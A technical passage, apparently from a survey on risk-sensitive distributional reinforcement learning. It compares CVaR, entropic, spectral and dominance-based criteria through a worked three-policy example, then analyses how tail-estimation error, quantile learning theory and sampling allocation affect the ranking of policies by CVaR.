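At level 0.1, Steady scores 5, Mixed 0 and Gamble −20, the reverse of their order by mean. At level 0.5, the worst half of Gamble's outcomes consists of a return of −20 with probability 0.1 and a return of 12 with the remaining probability of 0.4. The average is $(0.1 \times (-20) + 0.4 \times 12)/0.5 = 5.6$. Mixed scores 5.4 and Steady 5, so the ranking again matches the order by mean.

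The common description of CVaR as the average of the returns that do not exceed the VaR is correct for continuous distributions, as Godbout and Durand note, but it can fail when the distribution has jumps. Gamble's VaR at level 0.5 is 12, and no return exceeds 12, so this method gives the mean, 8.8, instead of the CVaR, 5.6. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* works out the properties of CVaR for distributions with jumps. These properties matter here because C51 and QR-DQN learn distributions that consist entirely of jumps.

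A different formula gives the same number without any quantiles. Marthe traces it to work published in 2000 by Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_s \Bigl\{\, s - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s - Z)_+\bigr] \Bigr\}$$

Here $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and $s$ acts as a target. A higher target increases the first term, but the formula subtracts the average shortfall across all runs, divided by $\alpha$. For Gamble at level 0.5, a target of 12 gives $12 - 0.1 \times 32/0.5 = 5.6$. Raising the target to 13 makes every run fall short and lowers the result to 4.6. The target that gives the highest result is the VaR, so the calculation gives both the VaR and the CVaR.

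CVaR can also be interpreted as a worst-case mean when the probabilities may be wrong. Godbout and Durand write it as the lowest mean an opponent could produce by changing the outcome probabilities without multiplying any of them by more than $1/\alpha$. At level 0.5, the opponent can double the probability of Gamble's disaster to 0.2, and the mean becomes $0.8 \times 12 - 0.2 \times 20 = 5.6$. A user who suspects that the disaster is up to twice as likely as the data suggest can therefore treat 5.6 as a safe estimate of the mean.

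A lower level $\alpha$ makes the ranking more cautious. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0, CVaR approaches the worst possible return, and at $\alpha = 1$ it equals the mean. CVaR ignores returns above the $\alpha$-quantile, so at level 0.1 Steady ties with a policy that returns 5 one time in ten and 1,000 otherwise. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, call this problem "Blindness to Success", a name they take from earlier work.

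### Expected utility and entropic risk

Expected utility leaves the probabilities alone and changes the value of the returns. The user chooses a function $u$ that never decreases, applies it to the return of each run and averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[u(Z)]$$

If $u$ is concave, meaning that each extra unit of return adds no more utility than the one before, the ranking is risk-averse. For example, a user who counts every loss three times and every gain once would score Gamble at $0.9 \times 12 - 0.1 \times 60 = 4.8$, behind Mixed at 7.2 and Steady at 5. If $u$ is 1 at or above a threshold and 0 below it, expected utility is the probability of reaching the threshold. A person who owes 8 by tonight would use this function with a threshold of 8, and would rank Gamble first with 0.9 and Steady last with 0.

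A return of 0 contributes the same utility whether it is the policy's worst possible return or one of its best. Expected utility therefore cannot represent a preference for certainty beyond what the shape of $u$ implies.

Entropic risk is the special case in which $u$ is exponential, converted back into units of return:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\beta Z}\bigr]$$

Negative values of $\beta$ make the entropic risk measure cautious. For small $\beta$ it is close to the mean plus $\beta/2$ times the variance, and as $\beta$ goes to minus infinity it approaches the worst possible return. With $\beta = -0.1$ the approximation gives Gamble about 4.2, but the true score is −0.1. The exponential multiplies the weight of the −20 by $e^{2} \approx 7.4$ and that of the 12 by $e^{-1.2} \approx 0.3$, so the rare −20 lowers the score much more than the approximation suggests.

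Adding the same amount to every return raises every policy's entropic score by that amount, so the ranking stays the same. The measure therefore ignores how much the user already has, although a loss of 20 usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. The ranking does depend on the units of reward. With $\beta = -0.1$, Mixed ranks first, but if an engineer records the same rewards in units a tenth of the size, every return becomes ten times as large and Steady ranks first, unless the engineer also divides $\beta$ by ten.

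### Spectral and distortion measures

CVaR gives equal weight to all levels up to $\alpha$ and none to the rest. A spectral risk measure lets the weight fall gradually. Its formula is

$$\int_0^1 F^{-1}(q)\,\phi(q)\,dq$$

where the weights $\phi(q)$ are never negative, never increase with $q$, and add up to 1 over all levels. Moghimi and Ku credit the idea to Acerbi in 2002 and list several choices of $\phi$. One is a weighted average of the mean and CVaR, which repairs the blindness to success because every level has some weight.

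Another choice, dual power, uses $\phi(q) = n(1-q)^{n-1}$. When $n$ is a whole number, the score is the expected value of the lowest return in $n$ independent runs. With two runs, Mixed returns 9 both times with probability 0.64 and otherwise has a lowest return of 0, so it scores $0.64 \times 9 = 5.76$. Gamble returns 12 both times with probability 0.81 and otherwise has a lowest return of −20, so it scores $0.81 \times 12 - 0.19 \times 20 = 5.92$ and ranks first. With three runs, Mixed scores 4.6 and Gamble scores 3.3, both below Steady's 5.

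Distortion measures use the same integral with $\phi$ replaced by the slope of a function $g$ that rises from 0 to 1. If $g$ is concave, its slope never increases, so the result is a spectral measure. Other shapes can put extra weight on the best outcomes as well as the worst, which would suit somebody who buys both insurance and lottery tickets. IQN can compute distortion measures easily, because averaging its quantiles over levels drawn more often from the low end gives this kind of weighted average.

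Spectral measures don't adjust returns for how much they matter to the user, so doubling every return of a policy doubles its score. A loss of 40 counts twice as much as a loss of 20 at the same quantile level, even if the user can absorb the smaller loss but would go bankrupt from the larger one.

### Choosing the measure and the level

| Risk measure | Steady | Mixed | Gamble | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
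| Mean | 5 | 7.2 | 8.8 | Gamble |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 5 | 5.9 | −0.4 | Mixed |
| VaR, level 0.15 | 5 | 0 | 12 | Gamble |
| CVaR, level 0.1 | 5 | 0 | −20 | Steady |
| CVaR, level 0.5 | 5 | 5.4 | 5.6 | Gamble |
| Expected utility, losses tripled | 5 | 7.2 | 4.8 | Mixed |
| Entropic risk, β = −0.01 | 5 | 7.1 | 8.3 | Gamble |
| Entropic risk, β = −0.1 | 5 | 6.4 | −0.1 | Mixed |
| Entropic risk, β = −1 | 5 | 1.6 | −17.7 | Steady |
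| Worst of two runs | 5 | 5.8 | 5.9 | Gamble |
| Worst of three runs | 5 | 4.6 | 3.3 | Steady |

Each of the three policies ranks first under some reasonable risk measure, so the distributions alone don't determine a ranking; someone must also choose the measure and its level. Better learning cannot remove the need for this choice, because the example already assumes that all three distributions are known perfectly.

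The exact level may matter less than it appears from the table. At levels of 0.2 and above, Mixed has a CVaR of $9 - 1.8/\alpha$ and Gamble has one of $12 - 3.2/\alpha$. The order reverses within two percentage points, as Mixed overtakes Steady at level 0.45, Gamble overtakes Steady at about 0.457, and Gamble overtakes Mixed at about 0.467. A user therefore doesn't need to decide between 0.05 and 0.3, because both give the same order. The ranking at 0.46 is less trustworthy, because a change of less than 0.01 in the level can alter it. A user can compute the CVaR at every level from one learned distribution without further training, so it makes sense to plot the scores against the level before choosing a level.

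### Stochastic dominance

Some comparisons need no chosen level at all. A return $X$ dominates $Y$ in the first order if, for every threshold, $X$ is no more likely than $Y$ to be at or below it:

$$F_X(z) \le F_Y(z) \quad \text{for all } z$$

Equivalently, the quantile function of $X$ is at least as high as that of $Y$ at every level. Dominance is attractive because $X$ dominates $Y$ exactly when everyone whose utility never decreases with the return likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, a classical result that *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates. For example, Steady with its occasional bonus of 100 dominates plain Steady, even though the variance penalty ranks the version with the bonus far lower.

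First-order dominance leaves most pairs of interest unranked. *Gaussian-Dirichlet Posterior Dominance in Sequential Learning* (2017) gives the example of two bell curves with the same mean and different spreads. First-order dominance also cannot rank a certain return of 5 against a fair coin toss that returns 0 or 10, because the toss is more likely to return at most 0 but less likely to return at most 5.

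Second-order dominance ranks more pairs because it considers only risk-averse users. $X$ dominates $Y$ in the second order if every concave utility function that never decreases gives $X$ at least as high an average. The same condition in terms of the distributions is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{z} F_X(y)\,dy \;\le\; \int_{-\infty}^{z} F_Y(y)\,dy \quad \text{for all } z$$

*Stochastically Dominant Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Lyskawinski and colleagues, 2019) uses a third version that is easier to check, which requires the CVaR of $X$ to be at least as high as that of $Y$ at every level. The sure 5 passes this test against the toss, whose CVaR is 0 up to level 0.5 and then rises to 5 at level 1.

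None of Steady, Mixed and Gamble second-order dominates another. CVaR is the mean at level 1 and the worst return near level 0, so a dominant policy must be at least as good on both. In each pair, the policy with the higher mean has the lower worst return. Second-order dominance therefore cannot rank the policies whenever a user has to accept a lower mean for more safety, which is usually when people want a risk measure.

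For two policies with equally many sample returns, the test sorts each policy's returns from lowest to highest and compares the running totals. In Bista's drone example, the running totals for hovering are 8, 17, 26, 36, 46, 57, 68 and 80. Those for moving are −10, −4, 4, 16, 30, 46, 64 and 84. Hovering has the higher total in the first seven comparisons and the lower total in the last, so neither policy dominates. If the moving drone's best run had returned 16 instead of 20, hovering would have dominated.

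Searching for a policy that dominates all others usually fails. *Beyond Expectations* (2024) addresses this by defining optimality through a generalised dominance functional. Marthe describes the problem in terms of quantiles. The best achievable quantile at each level defines a distribution that dominates every policy's, but in general no policy produces it. In the running example, this distribution's quantiles would be 5 (from Steady) up to level 0.1 and 12 (from Gamble) above that level, and no available policy has only those returns.

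Dominance can also be used more modestly, as a safety condition. *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (2022) treats problems in which the solution must dominate a benchmark, such as the policy already in use. No risk-averse user would then prefer the benchmark to the solution. If the benchmark is the toss for 0 or 10, Steady and Mixed both dominate it in the second order, but Gamble does not. Of the two policies that meet the condition, Mixed has the higher mean. The user has to choose a benchmark instead of a level, which may well be easier.

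Martin and colleagues built second-order dominance into distributional learning. They studied choices between actions with the same average return and saw no settled way to choose a risk level for them, since the best level might vary from state to state. Their agent takes the action whose learned return distribution dominates that of every other action. If no action does, it picks at random among those with the highest average return.

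They tested the rule in a grid world with a cliff, where two routes to the goal had equal average returns but one had slightly random rewards. Over 50 trials, the agent that used dominance took the predictable route on average. It also fell off the cliff significantly less often during training than agents that used CVaR at fixed levels of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.45. But the rule only governed how the agents collected experience, and the policy they were learning still maximised the average return. The experiment supports dominance as a way to break ties, but it does not help a user choose between Steady and Gamble.

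### Coherence and independence

Since dominance leaves so many gaps, users need some other grounds for preferring one risk measure to another. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have. For a measure $\rho$ of returns, where higher is better, they are:

- **Monotonicity:** if $X$ is at least as high as $Y$ in every case, then $\rho(X) \ge \rho(Y)$.
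- **Translation:** a certain extra return of $c$ raises the score by $c$, so $\rho(X + c) = \rho(X) + c$.
- **Positive homogeneity:** scaling all returns by $k > 0$ scales the score, so $\rho(kX) = k\rho(X)$.
- **Superadditivity:** combining two risks never makes things worse than the sum of the parts, so $\rho(X + Y) \ge \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$. (For losses the inequality is the other way round, and its name is subadditivity.)

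CVaR and the other spectral measures have all four properties. The variance penalty violates monotonicity, as in the example with the bonus of 100, and entropic risk violates positive homogeneity.

VaR violates superadditivity. Suppose an investor puts half a stake into each of two independent copies of Gamble. Both halves succeed with probability 0.81. With probability 0.18 one fails and the total is $6 - 10 = -4$, and with probability 0.01 both fail and the total is −20. At level 0.15, the VaR is −4 for the divided stake and 12 for the whole stake on a single Gamble. Heath, in a talk also called *Coherent Measures of Risk*, warned that using VaR can discourage diversification in this way. CVaR at the same level rises from −9.3 to −5.1 when the investor divides the stake. According to Marthe, CVaR has since replaced VaR as the standard measure in the Basel III banking rules.

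Expected utility rests on a different set of axioms, which von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944. A person's preferences between distributions must rank every pair, be transitive, and not change abruptly when probabilities change slightly. The fourth axiom, independence, is the controversial one. It requires a person who prefers $A$ to $B$ to also prefer "$A$ with probability $p$, otherwise $C$" to "$B$ with probability $p$, otherwise $C$", for any third distribution $C$ and any probability $p$. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies all four axioms ranks distributions by the average of some utility function.

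CVaR violates independence. At level 0.25, it gives Steady 5, Mixed 1.8 and Gamble −0.8. If the agent instead flips a fair coin to choose between running the policy and receiving 20, the 20s make up the best half of all outcomes. The worst quarter of all outcomes is then the worst half of the policy's own, so the score equals the policy's CVaR at level 0.5. The scores become 5, 5.4 and 5.6, which reverses the ranking even though each policy was mixed with the same payoff at the same probability.

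The argument for independence is that the 20 should not affect the choice between policies, because that choice matters only if the coin does not award the 20. A user who ranks by CVaR would select Gamble before the toss, then want to switch to Steady if the coin did not award the 20.

But people often violate independence themselves. In Marthe's version of the Allais paradox, most people prefer a sure 10 million dollars to a 90% chance of 15 million. Most also prefer a 9% chance of 15 million to a 10% chance of 10 million. The second pair is the first with a 90% chance of nothing mixed in, so the axiom requires the same choice both times. The paradox shows that expected utility describes people's choices badly, though its defenders can reply that the axioms concern how people ought to choose.

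A better argument for CVaR is that some users are responsible for many runs at once. An operator who has promised that the worst quarter of all runs will average at least 5 has good reason to consider the coin, because it halves the share of runs that end in a loss of 20. CVaR is also measured in the units of the return and requires only a level, whereas expected utility requires a utility function that few users could write down. Most utility functions also violate the translation axiom in a way that affects rankings. For example, the person who owes 8 prefers Mixed to Steady, but after receiving 3 prefers Steady, which now covers the debt for certain.

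Marthe proved that, among risk measures that vary continuously with the distribution (in Wasserstein distance), only the mean and the exponential utilities satisfy independence and also rank distributions the same way when every return rises by the same amount. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh say that constructing criteria that are both meaningful and practical to compute is an open question, with mainly negative results.

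The objection to CVaR seems weak for ranking a fixed set of finished policies, because the user chooses once, before the run, and cannot change the choice later. The objection is much stronger when an agent must keep choosing during the run.

### One number, but not always an average

A risk measure assigns each policy a single number, so ranking by it is still scalar evaluation. Only stochastic dominance compares policies without such a number. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) treats the expected return, the usual objective, as one of many functions of the return distribution that a designer could maximise.

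The expected return is an average of summed rewards, so each reward contributes separately. Expected utility is also an average over runs, but a reward's contribution can depend on the other rewards in the same run. For the person who owes 8, a payment of 3 clears the debt if it follows a payment of 5, but is worth nothing if it follows a payment of 1. With an exponential utility and no discounting, the contributions of the rewards multiply instead of adding up.

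CVaR departs further from the usual objective, because no fixed score per run has an average that reproduces the CVaR ranking for all distributions. Any ranking by such an average satisfies independence, and the coin example shows that CVaR does not. For a given target $s$, the CVaR formula is an average over runs, but the best target depends on the distribution. At level 0.5, Gamble's best target is 12, which gives its successful runs a score of 12 and its disasters a score of −52, for an average of 5.6. Steady's best target is 5, which gives it a score of 5, while a target of 12 would give it −2. A method that turns CVaR into a reward therefore has to find the right target as well as the right policy.

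## Ranking a fixed set of policies, and how accurate the tail must be

When an engineer ranks finished controllers by CVaR, the order can be wrong only because of errors in the estimated return distributions. How small those errors must be for a correct ranking depends heavily on the level $\alpha$.

### A gap that guarantees the order

CVaR averages the quantile function up to level $\alpha$. If $F$ is a policy's true return distribution and $\hat F$ is the estimate, then

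$$\bigl|\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat F) - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(F)\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \bigl|\hat F^{-1}(q) - F^{-1}(q)\bigr|\,dq \;\le\; \frac{W_1(\hat F, F)}{\alpha}$$

The first step replaces the errors with their absolute values, so positive and negative errors cannot cancel. The second raises the integral's upper limit from $\alpha$ to 1, which cannot make the integral smaller. The error in CVaR is therefore at most the Wasserstein distance divided by $\alpha$.

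Now suppose the estimates for two policies both lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth. Each estimated CVaR is off by at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$. At worst, the estimate is too high for the policy that looks better and too low for the other one. The order is certain to be right if the estimated gap exceeds

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\alpha}$$

With an error of 0.1, the gap has to exceed 4 when $\alpha = 0.05$, while a gap of 0.2 is enough for a ranking by mean, where $\alpha = 1$.

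No smaller factor would work for all distributions. Suppose a policy returns 3 in one run in twenty and 5 otherwise, but the engineer's estimate is a certain return of 5. The Wasserstein distance is $0.05 \times 2 = 0.1$. The true CVaR at level 0.05 is 3 and the estimate is 5, so the error is 2, which equals the bound of $0.1 / 0.05$.

Unlike CVaR, value-at-risk (VaR) can be far off even when the Wasserstein error is small. Gamble, the policy that returns −20 with probability 0.1 and 12 otherwise, has a VaR of −20 at level 0.1. An engineer who estimates the probability of the disaster at 0.099 makes a Wasserstein error of only 0.032, but she estimates the VaR as 12 instead of −20. Her estimate of the CVaR is −19.7 instead of −20.

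The division by $\alpha$ allows for the possibility that the whole error lies in the tail. Stricter distances limit how much error can gather there. The 2-Wasserstein distance $W_2$ is the square root of the average squared gap between the quantile functions, so a large gap at a few levels counts heavily. It bounds the CVaR error by $W_2/\sqrt{\alpha}$. The largest gap at any level, $W_\infty$, bounds the CVaR error directly, whatever the level. For an error of 0.1 in each distance, the gaps that guarantee the order are:

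| Level α | Error of 0.1 in W₁ | Error of 0.1 in W₂ | Error of 0.1 in W∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |

Nobody can compute these distances without knowing the true distribution, so an engineer has to estimate them from a large set of complete runs or rely on theory.

### A small test on new tasks

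In *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*, Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024) used learned distributions to rank two policies by mean and by CVaR, and checked the rankings against complete runs. They made the test harder by choosing reward functions that were not used in training.

A learner such as C51 predicts returns for one reward function, so a new reward function normally means training it again. Wiltzer and colleagues instead learn where a policy goes. For a single run through the states $X_0, X_1, \dots$, the discounted share of time spent in state $x$ is

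$$M(x) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, \mathbf{1}[X_k = x]$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Because the route depends on chance, the shares differ from run to run, and the distributional successor measure is the probability distribution of the whole set of shares. Given any reward function $r$, the return of a run is

$$G = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_x M(x)\, r(x)$$

The older successor measure averages the shares over all runs, so it gives only the average return. One example in the paper is a T-shaped maze in which the policy turns right with probability 1/2, turns left with probability 1/3 and goes back with probability 1/6. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and that runs that turn right spend 0.8 of their discounted time in the right arm, while other runs spend none there. If a designer later adds a reward of 1 per step in that arm, the return is 8 in half of the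 runs and 0 in the rest. The average share is 0.4, which is enough to calculate the mean return of 4 but not the 1/2 probability of a zero return. The method requires the reward to be a deterministic function of the state.

In practice, the learner stores a few neural networks for each policy. Each network generates the states of one typical kind of run, and all the networks have equal weight, similar to the learned returns in QR-DQN. On four reward functions for a swinging pendulum, the learner's predicted return distributions were much closer to those from complete runs than the alternatives' predictions were. One alternative learned to predict a single step and used that to simulate long runs, but its errors accumulated.

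For the ranking test, Wiltzer and colleagues used a windy grid world, where random gusts push a moving point towards the corners. They trained the model on two policies and ranked them under two new reward functions, by the mean and by CVaR at level 0.4. All four rankings agreed with those from complete runs. Under one reward function, one policy had the higher mean and the other the higher CVaR, so a method that predicts only averages must get at least one of those two rankings wrong.

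This test is very small, since guessing would get all four comparisons right one time in sixteen. Level 0.4 is also a mild definition of the tail. It covers the worst 40% of runs and multiplies a Wasserstein error by at most 2.5, compared with 20 at level 0.05. The result shows that learned distributions can rank policies by risk on a new task, but it is weak evidence about rankings by the worst 5% of runs.

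### Where errors in the tail come from

Some errors come from the way an algorithm stores the distribution, and more data does not remove them. C51 moves any return outside its fixed range to the nearest end of that range, which can reverse a ranking even when both policies use the same range. Suppose policy A returns −50 with probability 0.02 and 5 otherwise, while policy B returns −10 with probability 0.06 and 5 otherwise. At level 0.1, the true CVaR is −6 for A and −4 for B, so B ranks first. If the range ends at −10, C51 records A's −50 return as −10. A's CVaR then appears to be 2 while B's stays at −4, so A ranks first.

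An algorithm that learns $N$ quantiles has only about $\alpha N$ in the tail. With 200 quantiles and $\alpha = 0.05$, the CVaR estimate averages ten of them. With 32 quantiles and $\alpha = 0.01$, the estimate is just the lowest quantile, at level 0.0156. That level lies above the worst 1% of outcomes, so the estimate would make the CVaR look too good even if the quantile were learned perfectly.

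Sampling adds its own errors because few runs end in the tail. A disaster with probability 0.01 is absent from 100 independent runs with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. If 20 policies all carry this risk and the engineer runs each 100 times, about seven will show no disaster. These seven will probably take the top places in her ranking. The best of many noisy estimates is usually too optimistic, and rare disasters make this worse.

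The data may also come from a different policy. Suppose an engineer wants to evaluate "always take the bridge" from the records of a driver who took the bridge in 50 runs out of 1,000. Only those 50 runs contain information about the bridge, and about 15 of them involve a jam. If the driver took the bridge only when the traffic report promised a clear road, the records may contain no jams at all. (What a learned distribution can reveal about hazards that are absent from the data is a separate question, which comes later.)

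The mismatch is worse on long runs for methods that rely on complete runs. If two policies choose the same action with probability one half at each of ten steps, only one recorded run in 1,024 matches the new policy at every step. Algorithms based on the distributional Bellman equation handle long runs better because they can join single steps from different runs, but they still need data on every kind of step that the new policy takes.

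### What theory guarantees for quantile learning

Several papers from 2026 work out how fast the sampling error shrinks when an algorithm learns $m$ quantiles for a fixed policy. They assume a finite number of states and actions, and continuous rewards between 0 and 1. Most also assume a simulator that produces a reward and a next state for any chosen state and action.

Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, draw $n$ samples for every state and action, build a model of the environment from them, and solve the quantile version of the Bellman equation in that model. They prove that the largest error in any quantile is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. Reducing this error to $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ samples for each state and action.

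The error in that result is the distance from the best answer that $m$ quantiles can give, which itself differs from the true distribution. Cheng and colleagues bound this difference by

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\omega\!\left(\frac{1}{2m}\right)$$

where $\omega(h)$ is the most that a true quantile function rises over any stretch of levels of width $h$. For example, with 200 quantiles and $\gamma = 0.9$, a rise of at most 0.05 over any stretch of width 0.0025 gives an error of at most 0.5.

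Without the assumption of continuous rewards, the bound may not shrink toward zero as the algorithm uses more quantiles. The bridge policy's quantile function, for example, jumps from −1 to 8 at level 0.3, so the bound stays above 9 however many quantiles the algorithm uses. Even a slight misplacement of the jump produces an error of 9 at some level, although it barely changes the CVaR.

More quantiles describe the distribution in more detail, but the outermost ones lie closer to levels 0 and 1, where returns may be very sparse and estimates unstable. It was therefore unclear whether adding quantiles makes the estimated distribution as a whole less reliable. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, found that this depends on the distance used to measure the error. If the probability density of the rewards stays above some positive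 minimum, even the largest quantile error is of order $1/\sqrt n$, regardless of the number of quantiles $m$. If the density falls to zero at the ends of the range, the errors in $W_1$ and $W_2$ are still of order $1/\sqrt n$, because each unstable quantile has a weight of only $1/m$, which is small enough to offset its instability.

For the stricter distances $W_p$ with $p > 2$, which put more emphasis on the worst quantiles, the bound grows with the number of quantiles $m$, in proportion to $m^{1/2 - 1/p}$. Cheng and Zhang constructed a two-state environment where no method can avoid growth at nearly this rate.

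Together with the bound $W_2/\sqrt\alpha$, the result for $W_2$ implies a CVaR error of order $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, on top of the error from using finitely many quantiles. To keep this error the same when $\alpha$ is halved, an engineer needs twice as many samples, and halving the error at a fixed $\alpha$ requires four times as many. These ratios are useful for planning, but they don't give her a number to compare with her estimated gap, because the constants in the bound depend on the unknown environment and can be very large. In the bound by Cheng, Peng and Zhang, the constant grows at least as fast as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

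These results concern a learner that first builds a model. QR-DQN and similar algorithms instead adjust each quantile slightly after every sample. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, studied this rule without neural networks, with one sample for every state in each of $T$ rounds. A constant step size $\eta$ soon removes the influence of the starting guess but leaves fluctuations of order $\sqrt\eta$ in the estimates. If the steps shrink in proportion to $1/t$ and are well tuned, the largest quantile error is of order $\sqrt{m/T}$, again apart from logarithmic factors. The right tuning depends on properties of the environment that the user does not normally know.

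Cheng, Li and colleagues proved that this rate also holds for extreme quantiles, because lower noise makes up for weaker corrections. When the estimate of an extreme quantile is wrong, few returns lie between the estimate and the true value, so the average correction is weak. But the corrections are also less noisy, because the indicator that drives the update has a variance of $\tau(1-\tau)$ at the correct quantile, which is 0.25 at the median and about 0.01 at level 0.01.

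A ranking also needs some measure of confidence. Cheng, Peng and Zhang provide confidence intervals for the average of any smooth function of the return. These intervals do not directly apply to the shortfall $(s - Z)_+$ in the CVaR formula, because it has a kink at $s$. They also rely on the estimates being approximately normally distributed, which may take an enormous amount of data. The proven bound on the departure from normality is of order $m^{13/4} n^{-1/4}$ for $m$ quantiles and $n$ samples for each state and action. It bounds a difference between two probabilities, which can never exceed 1, so it is informative only when it is below 1. With ten quantiles, ignoring constants and logarithms, that takes more than $10^{13}$ samples for each state and action.

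*Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) constructs intervals for weighted sums of the quantiles while learning is under way. These do apply to CVaR, because the CVaR of a distribution with $m$ equally likely returns is a weighted sum of the lowest ones. If the engineer fixes the number of rounds $T$ in advance, the interval's length is of order $1/\sqrt T$. If she wants to check the results repeatedly and stop as soon as one policy is clearly ahead, she needs intervals that hold at all times simultaneously. Their length is of order $\sqrt{\log\log T / T}$, which is the best possible rate. After a million rounds, the extra factor of $\sqrt{\log\log T}$ is only about 1.6.

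When the intervals for two policies do not overlap, the engineer can be fairly confident of their order. But the intervals surround the CVaR of the $m$-quantile approximation, so a narrow interval can still miss the true CVaR if $m$ is too small. None of these theorems covers deep networks.

### Why a ranking can survive wrong tails

The gap that guarantees a correct ranking is often far larger than necessary. Groom and colleagues froze a policy for a simulated robot task and compared learned return distributions with 200 complete runs from each of 1,578 starting points. C51 was the most accurate method, with a typical 2-Wasserstein error of 12.2. With an error of that size, the guarantee at level 0.1 would require a gap of more than 77. For comparison, an extra reward of 1 at every step forever would add 100 to the return at their discount factor of 0.99.

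Yet inaccurate predictions can still lead to good decisions. Groom and colleagues also tested several methods on Machine Replacement, a standard problem of deciding when to replace a deteriorating machine, with CVaR at level 0.1 as the criterion. C51 and IQN both found the best policy by this criterion, with an average CVaR of −18.50 over six random seeds. Their own flow-based method, which sorts noise values and returns before pairing them, scored −18.55. Without the sorting, the same method settled on the policy with the best average return, whose CVaR was −20.08. These agents were choosing actions, not ranking finished policies, but both tasks require estimating the tail from a learned distribution.

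The sorted flow was far from exact in separate tests on returns that clustered around two, three or four values, with 2-Wasserstein errors about four to six times those of IQN. But it chose correctly in every state of another task, where agents had to choose by the 0.9 quantile between a safe action with a higher mean and a risky action with a chance of a very high return. The unsorted flow, which blurs separate outcomes together, chose correctly 12% of the time when it moved each number in two steps and 57% of the time with 32 steps.

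The unsorted flow succeeded in a companion task where the two actions had the same mean and differed only in variance. Blurring made both distributions wrong but left their 0.9 quantiles in the right order. A ranking depends only on the difference between two scores, so an error that raises both by 5 does not change it. Errors at quantile levels above $\alpha$ do not affect CVaR, and when the true gap is wide, the ranking can still be correct despite larger errors.

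Errors threaten the ranking when they affect the policies differently. C51's cut-off reversed the order of A and B because A's losses were rarer but more severe. A similar reversal can happen when the engineer has plenty of data on a cautious policy and very little on a bold one, or when only one of the policies can lead to a rare disaster. In these cases, a good overall accuracy score is weak evidence that the ranking is correct.

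Sometimes the tail adds nothing to the ranking. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, consider tasks in which most runs achieve the highest possible return $x^*$. If the probability of anything less is below $\alpha$, the worst fraction $\alpha$ contains every failure and some of the perfect runs, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Z] - (1-\alpha)\,x^*}{\alpha}$$

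For policies with the same $x^*$, this ranks them exactly as the mean does. Suppose success returns 10, one policy returns 0 in 2% of runs, and another returns −5 in 1% of runs. Their means are 9.8 and 9.85, and their CVaRs at level 0.05 are 6 and 7. The engineer could therefore rank the policies by average return, but she would need a very precise estimate because the means differ by only 0.05.

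### Where to spend the evaluation budget

Learning about the tail from complete runs is inefficient because most of them go well. Bourigault and colleagues propose Tail-Influence Sampling for cases where the evaluator can start from any state and action and observe a single step. The method estimates the CVaR of one fixed policy, so ranking policies requires a separate estimate for each.

The method begins with a pilot, in which the evaluator samples every state-action pair equally often and fits a provisional model. She uses this model to calculate how much each observed outcome would change the estimated CVaR, adding up the effects if the same pair can occur at several points in a run. The standard deviation of these effects for pair $g$ is its tail influence $\sigma_g$. A pair has a high influence if its outcomes vary widely and the differences affect how bad the worst runs are.

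With $n_g$ samples for each pair, the expected squared error of the CVaR is approximately

$$\sum_g \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g}$$

For a fixed total budget, this is smallest when each pair's number of samples is proportional to its $\sigma_g$. For two pairs with influences 1 and 3 and a budget of 100 samples, an equal split gives an error of $1/50 + 9/50 = 0.20$, while a split of 25 and 75 gives $1/25 + 9/75 = 0.16$. The gain can be much greater. In one constructed case, the policy visits ten pairs equally often and their rewards have equal means and variances, but only one pair affects the tail. The best allocation has a tenth of the error of an equal split.

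The evaluator uses most of the remaining budget in these proportions, keeps a small share for equal sampling, and bases the final estimate only on the new samples. If the pilot misses a rare but serious outcome, the method will take too few samples from the pair that matters. Bourigault and colleagues therefore added an anchored version, which averages the tail-based shares with shares based on how often the policy visits each pair. With enough data, this version's squared error is at most twice the best achievable.

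They tested both versions at level 0.1. On CliffWalking, a grid world with a cliff edge, the plain method's squared error was 76% lower than that of complete runs with the same number of steps, and 41% lower than that of sampling by visits. A 76% reduction in squared error roughly halves the typical error, so an evaluator could distinguish policies that are about half as far apart. On an inventory problem, the plain method needed 26% to 30% as many steps as complete runs to reach the same accuracy. But when every pair mattered equally, its squared error was four to five times that of equal sampling, because it used some of its samples on a pilot and then allocated the rest using the pilot's noisy estimates.

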